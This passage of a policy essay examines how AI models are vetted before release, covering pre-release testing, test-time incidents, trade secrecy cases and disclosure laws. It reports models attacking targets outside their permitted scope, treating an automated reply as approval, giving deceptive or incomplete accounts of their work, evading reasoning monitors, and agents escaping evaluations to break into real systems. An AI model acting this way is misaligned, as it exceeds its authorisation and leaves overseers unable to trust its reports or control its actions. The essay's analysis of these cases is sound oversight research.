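It was harder to establish how Astra would use those capabilities. Astra had scored well above GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of whether a model stays within its permissions, but AISI's pre-release testing produced the opposite ranking. AISI put the models in a simulated security exercise and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on) against targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

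AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Unlike the two older models, which never asked for permission, Astra often asked first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

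Some of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may reflect skill, since a model has to be good at attacks to complete one. But AISI found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models. AISI had also switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, so the figures don't describe what an ordinary customer would see. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

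Both sets of tests could be right, because OpenAI and AISI tested Astra in different kinds of situations. A customer's situation may resemble neither. Nobody knows which features two situations must share for Astra to behave the same way in both, so an approver can't decide which result to rely on for that customer.

OpenAI had at least some of these findings when it decided to release the model. Its system card included outside evaluations in which Astra attempted such attacks. Socket, a software-security company, complained in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out those evaluations while advertising Astra's clean result on OpenAI's own test. AISI published its account on September 28, more than three weeks after the launch.

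AISI used information about earlier incidents to assess the model and thinks testers could do much more of this. It also wrote that a full assessment would require spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, and called this "an urgent and open technical question".

Outside testers later underestimated the models' capabilities too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, passed in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also passed in every run it finished, while Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra typically took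 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

This was more a failed forecast than a failed safety test, because OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra in its highest cyber category. The result also has serious limits, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models an easier starting position than intended. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, and better tools or a human helper could improve on them. The result is awkward for an approver because the people who designed the test had followed these models closely and still misjudged how long it would last.

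### Catching a fault without understanding it

GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the clearest success of pre-release testing. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 as a model that was better at long tasks and needed less human help. Internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and the company cancelled the release.

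Someone who thinks the difficulty of understanding models is exaggerated could cite this as strong evidence. OpenAI tested a product, found problems and kept it off the market, much as a drug company might. AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's early warning about its cyber capabilities also support this view. If testers keep finding faults before release, it may not matter much that nobody can interpret the weights.

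These cases show that tests before release are useful, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason for regulators to keep asking for them. But a tester can catch a fault after seeing it only once or twice, without knowing what causes it, when else it will appear, or what other faults the model has. Each catch showed that a fault was present, and no number of catches gives an approver the evidence of absence needed to rule out a severe harm.

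A developer who understood a fault caught in testing could remove it and explain why it won't return. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's findings that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

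So the new model was still weak at reporting honestly on its work, one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from the public. It may still be much better than GPT-6.1 at this, and OpenAI may reasonably have judged that the remaining weakness was tolerable. Jain said that decisions about safety and alignment involve a trade-off. An outsider would need all three models' results on the same tests to check OpenAI's judgement, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not even name the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 had done worse.

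thezvi draws a gloomier conclusion. He expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that developers are losing ground. That follows if the scores really are becoming less reliable, but the scores themselves can't show it.

### The missing denominator

We can learn very little about how often testing works by counting these cases, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find.

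As an invented example, suppose the models released in one year have 100 serious faults in total, and pre-release tests catch 50. If developers quietly fix 45 of those and announce 5, and 20 of the missed faults cause public trouble, the public record shows 5 catches and 20 misses, so the tests appear to catch 20% of faults. If developers instead announce all 50 catches and only 5 of the missed faults surface, the same tests appear to catch 91%. The public record doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

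Companies mostly decide what goes into that record. A developer may get credit for caution if it cancels a launch, but it has little reason to mention a fault it fixed during training. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. If the flattery had been milder, people might have put up with it without knowing that anything had changed. In September 2026 the company was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing, and said it might find more incidents.

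The faults that come to light are also the easier ones to notice. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o was flattering them. But if a model wrote slightly insecure code for one customer in 10,000, each victim would see an ordinary bug, and perhaps nobody would ever connect the cases. The record therefore gives a minimum for how much testing misses, and it is poor evidence that subtle faults are rare.

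### Harm before release

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open machine-learning models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its own internal cybersecurity evaluations. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the incident led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks while it improved its defences. The harm came from the test itself rather than from a customer misusing a product or a bad decision to release a model.

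Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cyber evaluations, because somebody had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

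AISI also had an incident, and unlike in most of these cases, the total number of runs is known. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, it found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, with the classifiers that prevent misuse disabled. The 8% comes from a single challenge and depends heavily on one model, so it isn't a general rate. But professional testers of dangerous capabilities had built this challenge, and they discovered the problem only after the agents had acted.

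In that challenge, the agents' instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. According to OpenAI, AISI had also given them live internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. Internet access makes a test predict real use better, but it also means the test can hurt real people. Cutting it off is safer, but the model may then more easily recognise that it is being tested. Careful engineering can reduce this conflict but probably not remove it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems, but only after cutting off their internet access.

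### Release as the checkpoint

Approval at release would have come too late to prevent any of that summer's incidents, because the models caused the damage during testing. Worse, a rule that required more evidence before release would have led to more tests of the kind that went wrong, unless it also set conditions for running them.

Testing before release comes too early to catch some other faults. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, because users adapt to a system and find purposes for it that nobody planned. They also point out that a developer's own staff have the deepest access to a model, while users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests don't produce. They want auditors to keep monitoring systems in use,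 with statistical limits on how often a system may violate a stated requirement. The GPT-4o update fits this argument well, because nobody was sure of the problem until real users had the model. OpenAI could then undo the update in a day because it hosted the model itself.

Developers have begun to add checks earlier in development. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra might reach the Critical level of its framework, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can call in a security team to interrupt it. The framework now requires stronger safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. These steps are sensible, but the monitors depend on reasoning that has become less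 revealing, and the company decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to need these measures.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining the developer as well as the model. Assessors would analyse the company's internal incidents, ask whether its training may be suppressing evidence of something worse, and assess whether agents working inside the company could do serious harm undetected. Such a review doesn't depend on a launch, so it could cover a model that is never released. It would also require the developer to hand over material that outsiders can't get by testing a finished product.

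There is still a good case for checking models at release. It is the last point at which a developer can keep a model from millions of people and, if the weights are downloadable, the last point at which anyone can. Regulators can also see a public release, whereas internal use may have no clear start. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model with known faults away from its customers. But the company had already trained and tested that model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so at that same stage, before release.

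## Court cases and disclosure studies on trade secrecy

METR's proposal to examine a developer as well as its models would require companies to hand over material that the law mostly lets them keep secret. Courts have ruled on when people affected by a program may inspect it, and researchers have counted what AI companies disclose voluntarily. Both help separate the part of the problem caused by secrecy from the part that would remain without it.

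### What developers withhold

A trade secret is information that is worth money because other people don't have it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that whether something qualifies depends on the facts of each case. No office reviews the claim in advance, as a patent office does with patent applications, so a company can treat almost any internal file as a trade secret until somebody disputes it.

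Trade-secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it generally lets a rival study a product on the open market and work out how it was made. Developers therefore have employees and outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and have customers accept terms of use that may forbid them to extract a model's workings or use it to build a competitor.

| What | Usual protection | Who outside the company sees it |
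|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trade secret, contracts with staff and hosting companies | Anyone, if the developer publishes them, and otherwise hardly anyone |
| Training data | Trade secret, licences from data suppliers | The public gets a summary where a law requires one |
| Training methods | Trade secret, agreements with staff | Readers of whatever research the company publishes |
| Internal test results | Trade secret, agreements with outside testers | The public gets the results chosen for system cards, and invited testers may get more |
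| Hidden instructions and filters | Trade secret, terms of use | Hardly anyone, though some developers publish their instructions |

### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on which of these things she gets and what she may do with them. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, list four kinds of use: sampling a model's outputs, inspecting its parts, fine-tuning it (training it further) and modifying it. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues drew the lines differently in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024):

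- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- White-box access gives her the weights and activations, and lets her fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

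Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. An auditor with black-box access sees only the refusal. With grey-box access, she might see that the model gave the refusal's opening words a probability of 99.9%, so about one attempt in a thousand would have started differently. Measuring that with black-box access would take thousands of queries. With white-box access, she could fine-tune a copy until it stopped refusing and have a chemist check its answers, which would separate what the model can do from what it tends to do. The developer's records might then show that the training data had included her test questions.

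Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need the last two levels, and that they can get most of the benefit without receiving the weights. The developer can run the auditor's programs on its own computers and return only the results, which they call de facto white-box access. AuditBench gives reason to doubt how much auditors would gain from white-box tools that read or alter internal signals, since those tools did worst on the hardest targets. Fine-tuning a copy is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights.

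### A sentence in Wisconsin

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing showed that Loomis had scored high on all three scales of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison anyone, but the judge cited them among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

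Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, kept the method secret. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The court noted that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and that the COMPAS score had not been decisive. It also reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records used to produce the score. The court allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS, provided that future reports carried written warnings, including one about the tool's secrecy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

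The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Eric L. Loomis* without seeing how COMPAS weighs its inputs. It also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. One justice disagreed with that refusal and said so in a concurring opinion.

Disclosure would have identified the comparison group and shown how much gender affected the score, which was another of Loomis's complaints. It wouldn't have shown how well the scores predict reoffending in Wisconsin, which requires records of what defendants did afterwards. Outsiders with such records can measure much about the scores' accuracy without the formula. Rost cites one study in which COMPAS did only marginally better than untrained volunteers, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica in which Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. Disclosure also wouldn't have settled the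 legal and moral question of whether a judge should sentence one person by comparison with a group.

### DNA software in New Jersey

In April 2017 two police officers saw two men fire into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They found a revolver and a ski mask along the route by which Corey Pickett had fled. The DNA on the revolver didn't meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so the prosecution sent the data to a company called Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates a likelihood ratio:

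likelihood ratio = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person did)

A ratio of one million means the data are a million times more probable under the first assumption than under the second. In a very small sample, some of the suspect's DNA may go undetected and stray DNA may appear. The program has to model both, so the ratio depends on the program's modeling assumptions and on whether the code implements them correctly.

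Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code of Cybergenetics' program. According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), the company offered only restricted access, under which the defence expert could take handwritten notes but not run the program. The trial judge refused to order fuller access. In February 2021 the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that ruling in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

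The court held that when prosecutors rely on new software of this kind, the defence may examine its source code, test records, bug reports and change logs, under an order that protects the company's secrets. The defendant must first show a particular need for them. The trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including what experts say in support; how specific it is; how to safeguard the company's property; and anything else unique to the case.

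Earlier code reviews seem to have influenced the judges. New Jersey's highest court had once ordered a breathalyser maker to open its code for review, and reviewers found significant errors. In 2017 a review of FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, found it unreliable and said it did not work as intended. The judges also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix (2021) replied that some statements about its software in the case's supporting briefs were wrong.

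Of these cases, this one is most like approval before release, because the hearing was held to decide whether the prosecution could use the program's results at all. The judges relied on a report by the US president's science advisers, who had distinguished two questions about such programs: whether the method is scientifically valid, and whether the software carries it out correctly. An expert with the source code can answer the second question, so disclosure could have settled a large part of what the hearing had to decide.

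The same order would achieve much less against a chatbot developer, because even faultless source code reveals little about how the weights will make the model behave. The test records, bug reports and change logs would probably be more useful than the code.

### A credit score in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how the assessment worked. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Austrian law generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret.

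The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on February 27, 2025. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula is not enough. A member state also can't deny access automatically whenever a company claims a trade secret. The company must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

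The judges interpreted the law and did not examine the scoring method. If the method is a short formula, their ruling should settle the customer's complaint, because somebody can read the formula and put it into words. It's less clear what a company could offer if the assessment came from a large network. The court suggested that the company could tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work that out for any model by changing the inputs and running the model again. But it can't describe the principles that the network "actually applied" if nobody knows them, and a supervisor who is shown everything in confidence won't know them either.

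### xAI and California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for generative AI systems released in 2022 or later. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that the law doesn't require developers to disclose weights, architecture or full datasets, and that it relies on the state's general unfair competition law for enforcement.

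xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three arguments: that forced publication takes its property without compensation, that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague to follow.

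On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that, on the property claim, he accepted that dataset details could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too abstract for him to tell whether its own were. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody can comply without revealing something valuable.

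The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning on speech. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state may regulate if the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them, since somebody might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, if evidence showed that the summaries help consumers very little.

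xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on November 18, and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

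The property claim in the case matters for approval before release. In a 1984 dispute between Monsanto and the Environmental Protection Agency, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that a company can't claim a taking if it submits data to register a pesticide knowing how the government may use the data. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 is more open to a challenge because it also covers models released before the law existed. A rule that applied only to future releases, and told developers in advance what they would have to submit, should be safer from such a challenge.

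When Judge Bernal ruled, after written and oral argument, xAI had described its datasets to him only in general terms. Even a full victory for California would reveal little about how Grok behaves. A summary of training data can show that a model learned from medical texts, but that model can still recommend the wrong dose. According to Popular AI, an illustrator who suspects that Grok learned from her drawings may get a source and a range of dates to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

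Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, support AB 2013 and compare the summaries it requires to ingredient labels. One of their examples is a widely used set of training images in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The example is a strong argument for letting researchers inspect datasets but a weaker one for AB 2013, because a developer's summary would be unlikely to mention abusive images the developer hadn't noticed.

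### What regulators may see

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some access to secret material and requires them to protect it. Under Article 78, authorities may ask only for data that are strictly necessary to assess a risk, and must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, an authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has found that testing and documents are not enough. Under an annex, the outside bodies that assess some of these systems can get access to the trained model, including its "relevant parameters", only after other reasonable means have failed. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request access through an API (an interface that lets programs query the model) or by other technical means, including source code.

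These rules treat access to a model's internals as a last resort, whereas Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit should start with it. Leaving access until last makes sense for a payroll program, whose documents describe what it does. With a large learned model, however, a regulator may struggle to show that testing is insufficient, because tests will not reveal behaviour that can be detected only in the internals.

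Trade agreements also limit regulators' access to source code. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, no party may demand access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling the software. A regulator or court may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if it protects the code against disclosure. A regulator that wanted to look inside every model before allowing its sale would have to argue that each review is a "specific" examination, and a foreign developer could dispute that.

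It is unclear whether the clause covers weights. Nobody wrote them, and they are not an algorithm "expressed in" source code in any ordinary sense, so a regulator might be free to demand the weights even though the treaty protects the far less informative code that runs them. Negotiators drafted these clauses mainly to stop governments from requiring companies to reveal commercial secrets in exchange for market access. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for similar language in World Trade Organization talks, to leave room for regulating technology at home.

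### What companies publish

The best-known measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. They score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company reveals the sources of its training data. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in December 2025. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, including IBM, which scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14.

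Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers replaced many indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the averages are a poor guide to whether any one company became more secretive. The spread of scores within 2025 is more informative. IBM's score suggests that a company can reveal nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM doesn't compete at the frontier the way OpenAI and Anthropic do. Because the index counts only what companies reveal, a company could score 100 with a model that nobody understands.

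Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, asked if an outsider can tell whether the model a company now serves is the one it tested. They scored nine developers that sell access to their models, using 29 questions about version names, change logs, safety reports and similar matters. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| Practice | Developers out of nine |
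|---|---|
| Give models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compare the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Name the exact version that they tested | 1, in part |
| Let an outsider verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a version called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which dated version produced which results. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the released product, by stating that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but not all of the figures describe the released version.

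Even a version name may not always refer to the same model. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while it replaced the model behind it through ten releases in 19 months. A developer can also change the hidden instructions, the filters or the rules that decide which model handles a request, without changing the weights. If a model passes all 10,000 representative tests, its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That bound no longer applies if the developer rewrites the hidden instructions the next day, and a customer may have no way of knowing that they changed.

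Outsiders could repeat the tests, but Abraham and Bucknall count six developers whose terms may prohibit this. Of the six, only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. The other five forbid customers to use the service to develop competing products, which the researchers think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Counting all six relies on a strict reading of the terms, and an academic tester might well face no objection. But in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

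One researcher assigned all the scores, and a co-author checked the evidence but did not rescore, so another team might reach somewhat different totals. The zero in the last row is more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples and recorded the near misses. It covers only what outsiders can see, so a developer may still know exactly which version it tested.

This is purely a problem of secrecy, and fixing it doesn't require understanding the model. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already labels each version with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any of those contents change. An evaluator can record the hash and use it to request the same version later, though she still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

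### Reasons for secrecy

Secrecy has benefits, and they are largest for weights. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would get the result of an enormous investment for almost nothing and could run the model without its filters. If someone stole a copy of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic would permanently lose the ability to limit the model to a few partners. Kembery and colleagues add that releasing other information, such as a model's internal reasoning, might make its safeguards easier to get around.

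Publishing tests can also make them less reliable. Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not, and models may more easily recognise a test that was described in their training data. A would-be attacker could also use detailed results on biological weapons to choose which model to try and what to ask it.

Another argument for secrecy is that it protects investment. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports xAI's argument that it spent substantial time and resources acquiring varied datasets and that rivals would benefit from knowing the details. This is plausible for training data and methods, which a competitor could copy. It is much less persuasive for the faults a developer finds in its own model, which mostly interest customers and regulators.

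A developer can protect trade secrets without keeping them from everyone. In Pickett's case, the judges let one expert see the code under an order with penalties that, according to Criminal Legal News, include suspension of a professional licence, disciplinary action and prosecution for criminal contempt. The EU Court of Justice likewise sends disputed secrets to an authority or a judge. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a cruder approach by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which leaves readers unable to judge what is missing.

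A protective order suits source code better than model weights. Its penalties apply after a leak, which may be enough when the worst outcome is that a competitor gains an advantage. They are inadequate if the leaked weights can help people attack hospitals, because nobody can recall the file. For the most dangerous models, it is safer for the auditor to work on the developer's computers, as Casper and colleagues suggest. The auditor then has to trust that the developer has loaded the right model. To check, she could ask for the hash of the weights file during the audit and have an inspector compare it with the hash of the file on the servers that customers use, without either of them taking a copy.

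Confidential inspection also leaves the public relying on the inspector's competence and independence. The public already does this for medicines and aircraft, where much of the evidence is never published. The arrangement works less well when an inspector with full access still can't tell what the product will do.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models offer a way to test how much secrecy limits outside vetting. If secrecy were the main obstacle, outsiders should be able to vet these models far more thoroughly than closed ones, and in some respects they can. They can download the weights and compute a hash to confirm which model they are testing. They can also run as many tests as their resources allow without the developer watching, and fine-tune a copy to see what it does without its safeguards.

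Explaining or ruling out a model's behaviour is still about as hard when its weights are public. In AuditBench, investigators with white-box tools failed in most of their runs on the hardest targets, even though the models were copies of one whose weights are public.

Most open-weight developers still keep their training data and methods secret, so the test removes only part of the secrecy. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, discloses more about its OLMo models. It publishes the weights, the training data, the code and intermediate versions saved during training. It also offers a tool for finding passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. A match can show where a model may have picked up a false claim, but it can't show that the passage caused the output or how the model will answer a new question.

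Frontier developers already have full access to their own records, and this does not always let them explain what their models do. OpenAI could see everything about its GPT-4o update and still had to guess why it flattered people. The OLMo models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so full access to a frontier developer's records might reveal something more useful, but it is hard to see why a larger model would be easier to understand.

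Openness may reduce complexity indirectly, because more people can work on interpretability when they have models to study. AuditBench, for example, depended on an open-weight model. The two causes are therefore separate but related, and a developer that keeps its models secret probably slows the research that might one day make them understandable. Open weights also don't guarantee that hosting companies will disclose how they run a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq does not. Lower precision means rounding the weights, which can change the model's answers. A Groq customer can download the original weights and test them thoroughly, but can't be sure that Groq's version will behave the same way.

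## What laws and company policies require before release

Before a large model is released, most of the new rules require its developer to test it, record the results and explain how the developer will deal with the risks. They don't require anyone to understand the model. In the European Union and the United States, a developer that meets these requirements can release the model without an official's approval.

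| Instrument | What the developer must produce | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the largest models | Tests of the model and an assessment of serious risks | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public, and a state emergency office for some of it | The state's attorney general, mostly after the event |
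| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | That office and the attorney general |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and reports on whether they work | A committee of the company's own board | An auditor that the company hires |

Illinois will go further than the other two states by requiring independent audits from 2028.

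### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

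The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below California's 10^26. Developers can calculate this number before training begins, so it is a convenient way to decide whose models deserve attention, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular model is.

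OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice that spells out these duties. Under the code, a developer must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and why it considers them acceptable, normally by the time of release. It must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

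Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this chapter of the EU AI Act. It can test a model itself if it suspects a systemic risk or if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The evaluation unit is small, though, with 36 people five days before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

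The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. In October the Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins their agents committed during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

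Those requests exposed a disagreement about when the law begins to apply. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and specialists doubted that it covered the break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules would apply during testing only once the model had got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

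One recent European rule does set a condition for sale. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a developer may not sell a general-purpose tool if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it. In practice, compliance depends on whether the safeguards are adequate and whether the developer can show that they are.

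This rule seems workable for an opaque model. The law specifies the forbidden output, so a developer can measure how often its filters block requests for intimate images, even if it can't explain the model's weights. Someone still has to decide what success rate counts as "reliably", and people will keep looking for wordings that the developer didn't test.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a summary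 of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

SB 53 does not set a minimum safety standard. A company can comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company ignores its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law is therefore most effective against companies that fail to do what they promised.

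New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. New York's law will still be stricter in some respects, such as giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The ban would have required someone to decide whether an unexplained model's risk was reasonable. The final law leaves that decision to developers and requires them to describe how they made it.

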